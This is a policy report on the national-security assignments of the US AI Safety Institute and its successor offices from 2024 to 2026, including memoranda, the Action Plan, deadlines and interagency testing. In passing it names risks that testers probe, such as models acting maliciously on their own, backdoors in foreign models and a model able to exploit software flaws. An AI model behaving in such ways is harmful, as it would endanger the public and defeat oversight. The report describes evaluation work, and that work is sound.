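# National-security assignments of the US AI Safety Institute and its successors, and their coordination with other agencies, 2024 to 2026

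## The institute, its partner agencies and how they are given work

The US AI Safety Institute (AISI) is a small office of the US Commerce Department that tests advanced AI models for abilities relevant to national security, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. The Biden administration created it in November 2023. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and since autumn 2026 it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This report calls the office "the institute" under all three names.

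Joe Biden gave the institute national-security work in National Security Memorandum 25, signed on 24 October 2024 (the 2024 memorandum), and Donald Trump's White House gave it more in "America's AI Action Plan" of July 2025 (the Action Plan). In Washington, a tasking is an instruction that names an agency, an action and often a deadline. Some of the institute's taskings have produced public agreements, notices and reports. Others involve work in classified facilities, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether they were finished or abandoned.

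### A testing office inside a standards agency

The institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose mission, according to NIST's *Our Leadership Team*, is to advance "measurement science, standards, and technology". NIST distributes official time, sells reference materials that laboratories use to check their instruments, and keeps the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of software flaws. As a non-regulatory agency, it can publish voluntary test methods and guidelines, but it cannot make a developer hand over a model, hold back a release or pay a fine.

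The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) contrasts the institute with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, whose researchers crash cars with dummies in them, share the results with the public and prescribe national standards. The institute can run equivalent tests on AI systems, but it has no power to prescribe anything.

The reasons for placing the work at NIST mostly have to be inferred, because they are not well documented. The Biden administration first wanted guidelines, benchmarks and test methods, which NIST already produced; in January 2023 it had published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Some risks also have to be measured before they can be regulated, such as how much a model helps a novice grow a pathogen. In 2023 no federal law required developers to submit models for government testing before release, so testers depended on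 companies' voluntary cooperation. An office that cannot punish companies probably gets that cooperation more easily, though a company can withdraw it at any time.

### From AISI to CAISSI

On 30 October 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of AI, which gave NIST much of the technical work. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, a wiki entry, dates the institute to November 2023, when it was announced at the AI Safety Summit in Britain. The order does not mention an institute. The Commerce Department set one up to carry out its share of the work, which helps explain how the institute outlasted the order.

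The order lasted less than fifteen months. Trump revoked it through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports. *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), a White House fact sheet on Executive Order 14179 of 23 January, incorrectly attributes the revocation to that later order. The text of Executive Order 14179, available in the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, already refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110".

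In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned AISI into CAISI, dropping the word "safety" from the name. In slides from that month, NIST (2025) called the office industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing commercial AI systems and said it would "continue to operate within NIST".

The latest name goes with a change in federal vocabulary. Trump began arguing for the term "super intelligence" in a speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that he thought "artificial" made the technology sound fake. A week later he signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The full text, in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence"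 and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits.

AI researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human. Federal documents now use it for everything that US law defines as artificial intelligence, including quite modest software, because the order adopts the existing statutory definition. The new word therefore does not by itself change the scope of the institute's work. The order also gives the President's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose legislation with a new definition, which could change that scope if Congress enacts it.

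Agencies need not rewrite older regulations, presidential documents or contracts, so the 2024 memorandum and the Action Plan keep the old term. NIST's topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), is marked as modified on 30 September 2026, the day after the order. On 12 October, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters story on the website of the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, called the office CAISSI.

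### Is it independent of NIST?

An Associated Press article of 8 November 2026 is inconsistent about where the office now belongs. It describes CAISSI as "an independent division of the Commerce Department", but a few paragraphs later mentions that the head of the center's "parent institute" is also its acting director. These descriptions can hardly both be true if "independent" has its ordinary meaning, and the evidence favors the view that the center belongs to a parent institute.

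Before the renaming, CAISI was clearly part of NIST. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) listed it among its own AI programs, next to its Information Technology Laboratory. The center appears to have stayed in NIST after the renaming. A mid-November copy of the agency's news list has the phrase "NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for...", and later that month NIST's website still carried the center's official description, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. No Commerce Department order on the renaming is publicly known, so a formal change of status remains possible, but no public evidence points to one.

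It is less clear who directs the office day to day. According to The Information, a technology news site cited in the Reuters story, the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The institute is legally part of NIST, but if these accounts are right, it also takes some direction from the White House and is far from independent.

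### What the partner agencies bring

According to NIST, CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Unclassified testing can show whether a model gives detailed answers about nuclear physics, but often only people with access to weapons secrets can judge whether those answers would take someone closer to a working weapon, and those people work elsewhere in the government.

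The institute brought several of their agencies together in November 2024 in the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which it chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members. Going by their ordinary missions, this is what they have to offer:

- The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which spreads AI through the Pentagon, knows how the armed forces would use a model and where it could fail them.
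- The National Security Agency, the Pentagon's signals-intelligence agency, has classified knowledge of foreign hackers and of how to attack and defend networks.
- The Energy Department has supercomputers and scientists at its national laboratories, ten of which joined at the start, and its National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear stockpile, has the weapons knowledge for nuclear tests.
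- The Department of Homeland Security, with its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), knows the weak points of power grids, water systems and other critical infrastructure.
- The National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, has biologists who can tell a routine laboratory protocol from a dangerous one.

The contributions of each member agency are mostly not public. NIST announced that every member would lend expertise, technical infrastructure and resources, but gave no breakdown by agency. CISA is a partial exception, because its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes exercises in which officials and companies talked through security incidents involving AI systems. In the second exercise, participants tried out a draft playbook for sharing information during such an incident.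 These exercises were preparation for emergencies, not tests of a model's capabilities.

The taskforce had grown to more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to NIST. CAISI's current list of partners adds the White House science office and the intelligence community and omits the National Institutes of Health. CAISI presents the list as examples, so the National Institutes of Health may still be a member. The State Department is not on the list and was not among the taskforce's first members.

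### What a presidential instruction is worth

An office in Commerce has no authority to give orders to the Pentagon or the Energy Department, even when it chairs a taskforce. Instructions that bind several departments at once have to come from the President, and some forms of presidential instruction carry more weight than others.

An executive order is the most visible way to assign work to these agencies. Ballotpedia's *Unlocking Cures for Pediatric Cancer with Artificial Intelligence* explains that the President uses such orders to direct executive branch officials to take or stop some action, and that each order is numbered, cites its legal authority and appears in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. For example, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on AI and cybersecurity, on 2 June 2026, and the Federal Register published it three days later as *Promoting Advanced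 Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

An order of this kind binds officials because they work for the President, but it cannot override a statute or supply money that Congress has not voted. The "Super Intelligence" order has the usual closing clauses, which require agencies to carry it out consistently with the law and "subject to the availability of appropriations", and give no outside party a right to enforce it in court. If an agency misses a deadline under an order with such clauses, nobody can sue on the basis of the order alone. The President can insist that the agency comply, and Congress can ask questions or cut its budget, but often there are no consequences.

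A national security memorandum has the same legal force as an executive order. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded in 2000 that a presidential directive's effect depends on its substance, whatever its title. In practice, these memoranda differ because they go through the National Security Council staff, the President does not have to publish them, and they can have secret parts. The 2024 memorandum has a classified annex, so some of Biden's instructions are not public.

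The Action Plan is weaker. In Executive Order 14179, Trump required his advisers to develop the plan and submit it to him. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) calls it "a policy agenda identifying nearly a hundred Federal actions" and calls its contents "recommended policies". Raunak and Cihon (2026) reproduce a typical item in *AI Incident Management*, a set of NIST slides. The item begins "Led by NIST at DOC, including CAISI" (DOC is the Department of Commerce) and calls for work with the AI and cybersecurity industries so that incident-response standards cover AI. It has a lead agency and an action but no deadline.

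A recommendation can still have an effect if someone with authority adopts it. NIST explained in its May 2026 press release on Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, that it had renegotiated earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the Action Plan. The secretary can give NIST orders, so his directives supply the authority that the plan lacks.

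A change of president also affects the documents differently. Executive orders and national security memoranda stay in force until a president revokes or replaces them, unless they contain an expiry date. A new administration can stop working on an action plan without revoking it.

Revoking a presidential order ends the instruction, but whatever agencies have already built under it stays until someone dismantles it. So after revoking Executive Order 14110, Trump directed his advisers in Executive Order 14179 to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order. The 2024 memorandum fell within that review because Biden had issued it to meet a requirement of that order, but the revocation did not automatically cancel it. The TRAINS taskforce, which NIST had presented as a way of putting the memorandum into practice, continued under the new president and kept adding members.

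### Timeline

- 30 October 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- November 2023: US officials announce AISI at the summit in Britain.
- 24 October 2024: Biden signs the 2024 memorandum.
- 20 November 2024: AISI announces the TRAINS taskforce.
- 20 January 2025: Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148.
- 23 January 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14179, which calls for an action plan and a review of work done under the revoked order.
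- June 2025: Lutnick turns AISI into CAISI.
- July 2025: The White House publishes the Action Plan.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409 on AI and cybersecurity.
- 29 September 2026: Trump orders agencies to write "Super Intelligence" for AI.
- 12 October 2026: Reuters refers to the office as CAISSI.

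## What the October 2024 memorandum assigned, to whom and by when

Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) covers subjects as different as visas for AI researchers, power for data centers and the military's use of AI. It is nearly 40 pages long, according to *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, a briefing by the Washington think tank CSIS. Shaw (2025), in *The National Security Memo on AI*, counted more than 80 compulsory assignments to federal agencies.

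The institute's assignments are in section 3.3 of the memorandum, on risks to AI safety, security and trustworthiness. The President used the memorandum to tell the rest of the government what the institute was for, and a senior Biden official quoted by CSIS called the document "a formal charter" for the institute.

### The institute's job and its limits

Section 3.3(c) made the institute the government's "primary" point of contact with private AI developers for voluntary testing before and after a model's release. Developers that wanted a test, and agencies worried about a model, now had an obvious office to contact. Because the institute was not the sole point of contact, other agencies could still deal with companies directly.

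Biden also told the Commerce Department to build an "enduring capability" at the institute to lead unclassified pre-deployment testing for the whole government. He named four subjects: cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy", which roughly means what a model can do without a person directing it. Where appropriate, the tests also had to address risks to privacy, free expression and civil rights. The institute could add other subjects, but not nuclear risk, which Biden reserved for the Energy Department, probably because the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts information about nuclear weapons and a good test question could itself reveal some of it.

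Section 3.3(d) also limits the institute's role by leaving agencies to judge whether a model is good enough for their own uses. If the Air Force had wanted to plan supply flights with a commercial model in 2025, it would have had to make that judgment under a separate framework for national-security uses of AI. The institute would have assessed whether a hostile user could get dangerous help from the model.

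Section 3.3(d) excludes from the institute's testing responsibilities only evaluations of a model's suitability for the government's own national-security use. The Pentagon and the institute could therefore both test the same model, for different purposes. The law firm Covington wrote that the institute's testing responsibilities did not apply to AI systems used for national security purposes. That summary is a little too broad, because it suggests that a model left the institute's remit once the Pentagon bought it.

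### What the institute had to deliver

The institute's best-known task, in section 3.3(e)(i), was to "pursue" within 180 days voluntary preliminary testing of at least two frontier models before their release. The memorandum defines a frontier model by how close it is to the best current performance, with no fixed threshold of size or computing power, so each new generation of models would need new tests.

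The institute had to find out whether a model could:

- help with offensive cyber operations;
- speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons;
- carry out malicious behavior on its own;
- automate the development and deployment of other models with these abilities.

It then had to share feedback on risks and possible safeguards with the developer, the national security adviser and, where appropriate, other agencies. The timing matters because a developer can change a model more easily before launch than after millions of people have started using it.

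Under a literal reading of "pursue," the institute would have complied by trying to arrange two tests, even if the companies refused. Two completed tests, with feedback delivered before release, would be much better evidence that it had done what Biden wanted. The target was modest because, as Covington pointed out, the institute had already announced agreements with two US companies in August 2024 that gave it access to their major new models before and after release.

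The institute also had 180 days to issue guidance for developers of "dual-use foundation models", a term from Executive Order 14110 for large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security if misused. The guidance had to explain how to measure abilities relevant to biological weapons, chemical weapons and automated cyberattacks, and how to deal with societal risks such as harassment and impersonation. It also had to cover safeguards against misuse, ways to test those safeguards, and risk management from before development through release. NIST had already published draft guidelines on misuse risks in July 2024. Outsiders can check this task more easily than most because developers need to be able to read the guidance.

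By the same date, the institute had to "develop or recommend" benchmarks or other methods for measuring general abilities in science, mathematics, code generation and reasoning. It could comply by endorsing tests that others had built. Caleb Withers explained how general reasoning bears on national security in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2024), a collection of comments by researchers at the Center for a New American Security. Models at the time struggled to work usefully toward a goal over long periods. Withers argued that progress on this weakness could transform what they could do in several fields at once, from autonomous hacking to weapons research.

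The institute also had a task with no deadline. If it or any other agency determined that someone could use a model to harm public safety significantly, the institute had to be the main channel for telling the developer and recommending safeguards. Having one main channel spares a company conflicting messages from the National Security Agency (NSA), the Energy Department and others. The institute could only recommend safeguards, and Biden did not require it to tell the public. So if no warning is on the public record, officials may never have found such a model, or they may have warned a developer privately.

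Within 270 days, and at least once a year after that, the institute had to report to the President through the national security adviser. The report had to summarize the findings of safety tests, including tests that other agencies had shared with it. It also had to state whether the institute had thought safeguards necessary, how well they had worked, and whether the testing methods were good enough.

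Section 6 required a second report from the Commerce Department, due on the same day and then annually for at least five years. The commerce secretary had to account in it for everything the department had done in response to the memorandum and its classified annex. This report would be the closest thing to an official record of which Commerce assignments were complete. Biden did not require either report to be published.

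### What the other agencies had to do

Section 3.3(f) covers classified testing of cyber, nuclear and radiological risks. The NSA, through its AI Security Center, had 120 days to develop the ability to quickly and systematically test whether models could detect, generate or worsen offensive cyber threats.

The Energy Department, mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration, had the same 120 days to "seek to develop" the capability to test models for nuclear risks and radiological ones, such as the spread of radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. That wording is softer, but the specification is much longer. It includes infrastructure for classified and unclassified tests, automated evaluations, and an interface for red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful results out of a model. Energy also had to work out how to move models quickly and securely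 into its facilities.

Energy had 180 days to use all this to complete initial evaluations of a frontier model, and had to finish them within 30 days of receiving the model. It had to test the model without significant modifications and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning (further training that could make it more capable). The first of its own annual reports to the President was due after 270 days.

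Every agency that conducted or funded AI safety tests had to share the results with the institute within 30 days of finishing, as far as the protections for classified information allowed. This rule could have given the institute an overview of testing across the government, but classified results might have reached it late, in part or not at all.

Section 3.3(g) divides the work on classified tests concerning chemical and biological weapons among several agencies, with no single one in charge. Energy, Homeland Security and the institute had 210 days to write a roadmap together, in consultation with the Pentagon. Energy then had until day 270 to set up a pilot project with facilities for classified tests, while Homeland Security supplied threat information and helped to interpret results. *Memorandum Outlines U.S. Government's Role in AI Development* (Parrish, Thomas and Ghaffari-Tabrizi,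 2024) instead described Homeland Security as the responsible agency, in coordination with others.

The schedule was slower than for cyber and nuclear risks, where agencies had to start building the capability at once. This may be because others could mistake the tests for the development of offensive weapons, which the roadmap had to include safeguards against. An international treaty bans biological weapons, so secret American experiments on how well AI helps someone make a pathogen could alarm other governments.

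The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Summary of Biosecurity Provisions in the October 2024 National Security Memorandum* (2024) lists further biological tasks, with deadlines of up to 540 days. Several departments had to support tools such as software that screens orders for synthetic DNA. Agencies that released their own models trained largely on biological or chemical data had to adopt the institute's safety guidance where feasible.

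Section 3.3 does not name the State Department, whose main AI tasking, a diplomatic strategy, is in section 5.

### The deadlines

Biden set the memorandum's deadlines in days from 24 October 2024, so a 120-day deadline fell on 21 February 2025. The other dates are counted the same way.

| Tasking | Owner | Days | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability for classified cyber tests | NSA, with the institute | 120 | 21 February 2025 |
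| Capability for nuclear and radiological tests | Energy, with the institute and the NSA | 120 | 21 February 2025 |
| Tests of at least two unreleased frontier models | Institute | 180 | 22 April 2025 |
| Guidance for developers | Institute | 180 | 22 April 2025 |
| Benchmarks or other methods for general abilities | Institute | 180 | 22 April 2025 |
| Initial nuclear evaluations of a frontier model | Energy | 180 | 22 April 2025 |
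| Talks with researchers and publishers on releasing biological and chemical models | National Science Foundation, with the institute and others | 180 | 22 April 2025 |
| Roadmap for classified chemical and biological tests | Energy, Homeland Security and the institute | 210 | 22 May 2025 |
| Support for biosafety and biosecurity tools | Defense, Health and Human Services, Energy, Homeland Security, National Science Foundation | 240 | 21 June 2025 |
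| First annual report on safety tests | Institute | 270 | 21 July 2025 |
| First annual report on nuclear tests | Energy | 270 | 21 July 2025 |
| Pilot project for classified chemical and biological tests | Energy | 270 | 21 July 2025 |
| First annual report on all of Commerce's taskings | Commerce secretary | 270 | 21 July 2025 |
| Guidance on computer-based biological and chemical research | White House science, security and pandemic offices | 540 | 17 April 2026 |
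| Sharing of test results with the institute | All agencies that conduct or fund tests | 30 after each test | Continuing |
| Contact with developers, including warnings | Institute | None | Continuing |

Trump took office 88 days after Biden issued the memorandum and 32 days before the first deadline in the table, so all of the institute's dated assignments fell due after Biden had left office. Elsewhere in the unclassified text, only two deadlines fell within Biden's term. Both were for setting up groups, one on buying AI by 23 November 2024 and one for agencies' chief AI officers by 8 December. The 90-day deadlines fell two days after his term ended.

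The day after Biden signed the memorandum, and before the election, Vivek Chilukuri wrote in the CNAS collection that meeting any deadline after 20 January 2025 would depend on whether the next administration chose to take up the work. Officials could have finished some tasks before Biden left, though, because the deadlines were only the latest permissible dates.

### What "voluntary" meant

The memorandum put obligations on agencies but not companies. Shaw contrasted it with Executive Order 14110, which required some developers to report to the government under the Defense Production Act, a law that gives presidents emergency powers over industry. Under section 3.3, a company could refuse a test without breaking any rule. The memorandum also did not specify how early the institute should receive a model, in what version or for how long, so the institute had to negotiate these terms.

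The requirement to test two models is "subject to private sector cooperation", so the institute is not to blame if a company refuses, though it could still be blamed if it never asked. The memorandum also ends with the usual clause making its implementation subject to available funding, which gives agencies another excuse for not completing their assignments.

The institute depended most on companies' voluntary cooperation for tests before a model's release, when only the developer has the model. These were the tests Biden wanted from it first. Once a model is on sale, officials can often buy access like anyone else, and they can download an open-weight model, whose internal parameters are public.

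### How analysts reacted

Early comments on section 3.3 were mostly favorable. Withers praised the "enduring capability" because many of the tasks in Executive Order 14110 had been one-time reports and initiatives. He also welcomed the classified tests, arguing that unclassified ones have obvious limitations for risks such as nuclear proliferation. Parrish and colleagues reported that ITI, a trade association of technology companies, praised the institute's prominent role. ITI's praise is unsurprising because the companies got a single main contact and no new duties.

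Critics of the memorandum mostly focused on matters other than the institute's assignments. The American Civil Liberties Union complained that the public would learn too little about the AI tools that national-security agencies use, and that these agencies were being "left to police themselves". The institute did not judge the government's own use of AI, but a similar complaint applies to section 3.3, where Biden required reports to the President but none to the public.

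Geoffrey Gertz, another contributor to the CNAS collection, thought voluntary tests for privacy risks would work better if the United States had a comprehensive federal privacy law, because testers could then measure models against a legal baseline. Chilukuri worried about execution. He warned that agencies often resist reform and that the memorandum would need sustained pressure from senior leaders over many years.

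### Whether the memorandum stayed in force

It stayed in force until 5 June 2026, when Trump rescinded and replaced it.

On his first day, Trump revoked 78 of Biden's orders and other actions in the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), but not the 2024 memorandum. He gave the national security adviser 45 days, until 6 March 2025, to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend which to rescind. Neither this review nor the one under Executive Order 14179 led to a published rescission of the memorandum at the time, and a speaker on a 2025 podcast, Just Security's *Trump's AI Strategy Takes Shape*, described it as "still in place".

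The revocation of Executive Order 14110 made the memorandum awkward to read, because Biden had used the order's definitions in it and told the institute to build on guidelines issued under the order. The borrowed terms probably kept their meaning, so the assignments still made sense, but they now referred to a policy that the new president had rejected.

The memorandum's legal force is also weak evidence that anyone was following its instructions. Shaw pointed out in January 2025 that Trump could informally tell agencies to stop or change their work before issuing any formal document. He thought the testing provisions might survive because they placed no duties on companies, though he also considered a full repeal possible. The provisions survived at first, and the full repeal came about sixteen months later.

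Section 3(f) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) "rescinds and replaces" the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance". By then the 2024 memorandum was 589 days old and every first deadline in the table had passed, so the rescission is no excuse for missing one. It did cancel later rounds of the annual reports, including the institute's second, which would have been due by about 21 July 2026, about six weeks after the rescission.

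NSPM-11 has no equivalent of the institute's charter. It does not mention Commerce, NIST or the institute, and Trump did not address it to the commerce secretary. The institute did not have to close or stop testing, but after Trump issued NSPM-11 it needed another basis for its work, such as the commerce secretary's directives.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) justified the change by saying that the old memorandum had burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates" and left the armed forces dependent on single vendors. These stated reasons had little to do with the institute's tests. The "ideological mandates" may include the tests for bias and discrimination in section 3.3(c), but dependence on single vendors is about how the Pentagon buys AI, which section 3.3(d) had kept outside the institute's remit.

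Two experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, Vinh Nguyen and Horowitz, assessed the replacement differently in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Nguyen, a former NSA official, wrote that Biden's framework had routed frontier testing through NIST and that Trump's approach "brings testing in-house". This conflates two kinds of test. NSPM-11 directs the Pentagon, the NSA and the intelligence agencies to standardize their testing of AI for national-security use, but national-security agencies were already responsible for judging such systems under Biden. Trump removed the presidential instruction to test commercial models for dangers to everyone outside those agencies.

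The institute lost its place in the document altogether, but policy affecting national-security agencies may have changed less. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, saw "more continuity than change" in that policy.

The words "associated guidance" almost certainly cover the framework on the government's own use of AI, which the White House published alongside the 2024 memorandum. It is doubtful that they also cover technical guidance that the institute wrote for developers, since NIST can publish voluntary guidelines without a presidential instruction. The old classified annex presumably lapsed with the memorandum. Trump called for a new annex within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and any secret assignments that replaced Biden's would be in it.

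## How the assignments changed in 2025 and 2026

Trump left the 2024 memorandum in force until June 2026, but his administration began changing the institute's assignments in June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave it a new list of duties. The White House recommended more work for the institute in the Action Plan that July. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave new work on testing AI models to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA and did not name the institute.

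### Lutnick's statement of June 2025

Lutnick announced the change from AISI to CAISI on 3 June 2025 in a Department of Commerce press release, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. The release lists six duties and sets no deadlines, but the institute's staff had good reason to treat the list as instructions from their secretary.

Lutnick kept the institute's role as industry's main contact, its voluntary agreements and its unclassified evaluations, the duties that developers would notice most. The Department of Commerce named cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of risks to test for, which were three of the four subjects in Biden's memorandum.

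The fourth, system autonomy, is missing. Lutnick told the institute to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as" the other three, so it could still test what a model does without supervision, but he did not ask it to. He also left out several other things that Biden had required:

- tests for risks to privacy, free expression and civil rights;
- annual reports to the President;
- warnings to developers whose models turn out to be dangerous;
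- any mention of testing models before release.

A commerce secretary cannot cancel a president's instructions, so these duties formally continued until Trump rescinded the memorandum. But the commerce secretary had just renamed the office, and its small staff probably paid more attention to him than to the memorandum.

Most of the new duties concerned foreign competitors. Lutnick wanted the institute to assess the capabilities of American and adversary AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems, and the state of international competition. It also had to look for "malign foreign influence" and for backdoors, hidden features that make a system misbehave when triggered. Its partners inside the Commerce Department now included the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls. Abroad, it had to argue against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

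Tests of foreign models can achieve less than tests of unreleased American ones. If the institute finds a backdoor in a Chinese model that anyone can already download, it can do little except warn potential users.

Lutnick's explanation is hard to follow. He complained that officials had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". In the next sentence he promised that commercial AI would stay secure to "our national security standards". Carvao (2025), an opinion piece excerpted by the Harvard Kennedy School, called this language "somewhat contradictory". The list of duties suggests that Lutnick objected to the work on societal harms and wanted to keep the work on weapons and hacking.

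### The Action Plan's recommendations

The White House published the Action Plan on 23 July 2025. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, includes an unofficial copy of the text in its entry *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). In that copy, 16 different recommended actions name CAISI, and one of them appears twice in identical words.

The institute leads or convenes six of these, in some cases as part of NIST:

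- Evaluate frontier models for national-security risks, in partnership with developers and with agencies that have expertise in cyber and CBRNE (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive) risks.
- Assess adversaries' AI systems for vulnerabilities, backdoors and foreign influence, especially where American infrastructure and businesses use them.
- Study whether Chinese frontier models repeat Communist Party talking points or censor their answers, and publish the results "as appropriate".
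- Publish guidelines that help federal agencies run their own evaluations.
- Hold meetings at least twice a year for agencies and researchers to share what they have learned about building evaluations.
- Work with industry so that standards and tools for incident-response teams cover AI.

It shares another six with other agencies:

- Build and update national-security evaluations, with national-security agencies and research institutions (the recommendation that appears twice).
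- Collect and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects, with the intelligence agencies, the Energy Department and White House offices.
- Help American developers protect their technology from hackers and disloyal insiders, with the Pentagon, Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies.
- Write technical standards for high-security AI data centers, with the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the National Security Council.
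- Coordinate a hackathon in which academics test AI systems for weaknesses, with four other agencies.
- Recruit leading AI researchers, as several other agencies should also do.

In the remaining four, the institute mainly helps or advises:

- The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, runs a program on understanding and controlling AI systems and making them harder to attack.
- Homeland Security sets up a center for sharing information about AI security threats with operators of critical infrastructure.
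- The Office of the Director of National Intelligence publishes a standard on AI assurance for the intelligence agencies.
- Agencies use revised CISA playbooks for cyber incidents, under which their security officers consult the institute and others.

The recommendation on frontier models gives the institute a broader assignment than it had under Biden, who had reserved nuclear risk for the Energy Department. The department presumably still has to run any test that depends on secret weapons information. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, wrote that ensuring the government has the "personnel, expertise, and authorities" to guard against CBRNE risks should be a bipartisan priority. The plan addresses personnel and expertise through recruitment but gives the institute no new authority over developers.

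Another reason the plan gives for testing American models is that the United States is ahead in AI, so the dangers of its best models probably show what its adversaries will soon have. On this view, the institute's testing of American models is partly intelligence work.

### When is a recommendation carried out?

None of the 16 recommendations has a deadline, and only the one on meetings includes a number. An outsider could check compliance with that one by counting meetings, if the institute announced them.

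Most of the others describe continuing activities. If the institute had tested one frontier model in August 2025 and then stopped, it would have literally followed the recommendation to "evaluate frontier AI systems", but hardly anyone would call that a success. It makes more sense to judge the institute by whether it keeps testing important new models, before release where possible, and whether the tests cover all the risks that the plan names. Signs of failure would be long gaps between tests, major models that the institute never received, or whole subjects, such as explosives, that nobody tested.

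It is also hard to know which agency is to blame when a shared task is not done. For example, the institute cannot collaborate with a Homeland Security center that the department has not set up.

The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) attempts to audit the whole plan. As of 27 August 2026, it classed 7 of 103 recommendations as complete, 54 as partially implemented and 9 as in progress, and it could not verify the other 33 from public sources. Those 33 may include finished work that agencies kept private. A recommendation counted as complete only if it had a finished "public administrative output", so the method favors tasks that end in a publication. It could therefore miss private work by the institute, such as helping a developer keep hackers out.

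By August 2026, the institute had published evaluations of several Chinese models, which the Wilson Center took as evidence of "an operating evaluation function". On data centers, another of the institute's assignments, NIST had an initial draft, SP 800-239, that analyzes security gaps and offers basic recommendations. The draft is a start on the standards in the plan, but it is still some way from a standard that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies have agreed to.

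### What Executive Order 14409 assigns

Officials drafted the order out of alarm about Mythos, an AI model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Trump planned to sign the order on 21 May in front of technology executives, but called off the signing hours before the ceremony. According to Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, which reproduces the draft, his adviser David Sacks had taken industry's concerns to him the night before. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that "a few last-minute calls" were enough to stop even an order so deferential to industry.

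Trump signed a slightly different version twelve days later. In section 3, as printed in the Federal Register, he gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August 2026, for two jobs. They had to build a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary framework with developers, under which a company can:

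- ask the government whether a model it is developing is above the threshold;
- give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a covered model to "other trusted partners";
- help the government choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The window can last up to 30 days and has no minimum length. It ends with the release to trusted partners, which may come well before a public release, although some news reports described the window as a preview before publication.

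Read strictly, the order has the NSA's director set only the threshold, but commentators generally assume that he also decides which models are above it.

The institute gets no assignment. The three lead agencies must consult the commerce secretary, "through the Director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology", about the benchmark and the framework. They could easily use this route to ask the institute for help, but nothing requires them to. The list of officials whom the NSA's director must consult on his decision also omits Commerce, though it allows for others from the Pentagon. Tom's Hardware overstated NIST's role when it reported that NIST would build the classified benchmark together with the NSA and CISA.

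In the May draft, the agencies would have consulted NIST's director without going through the secretary. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, counts the switch to the secretary as one of two notable changes, along with the cut in the access period from 90 days to 30. The switch may be less significant than it seems, because Trump also addressed the NSA and CISA through their department heads, and it may have been a lawyer's edit to make the wording consistent.

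Section 2 of the order covers network defense and gives Commerce no role. Its main new measure is a Treasury-led clearinghouse where officials and companies coordinate to find software flaws and distribute patches.

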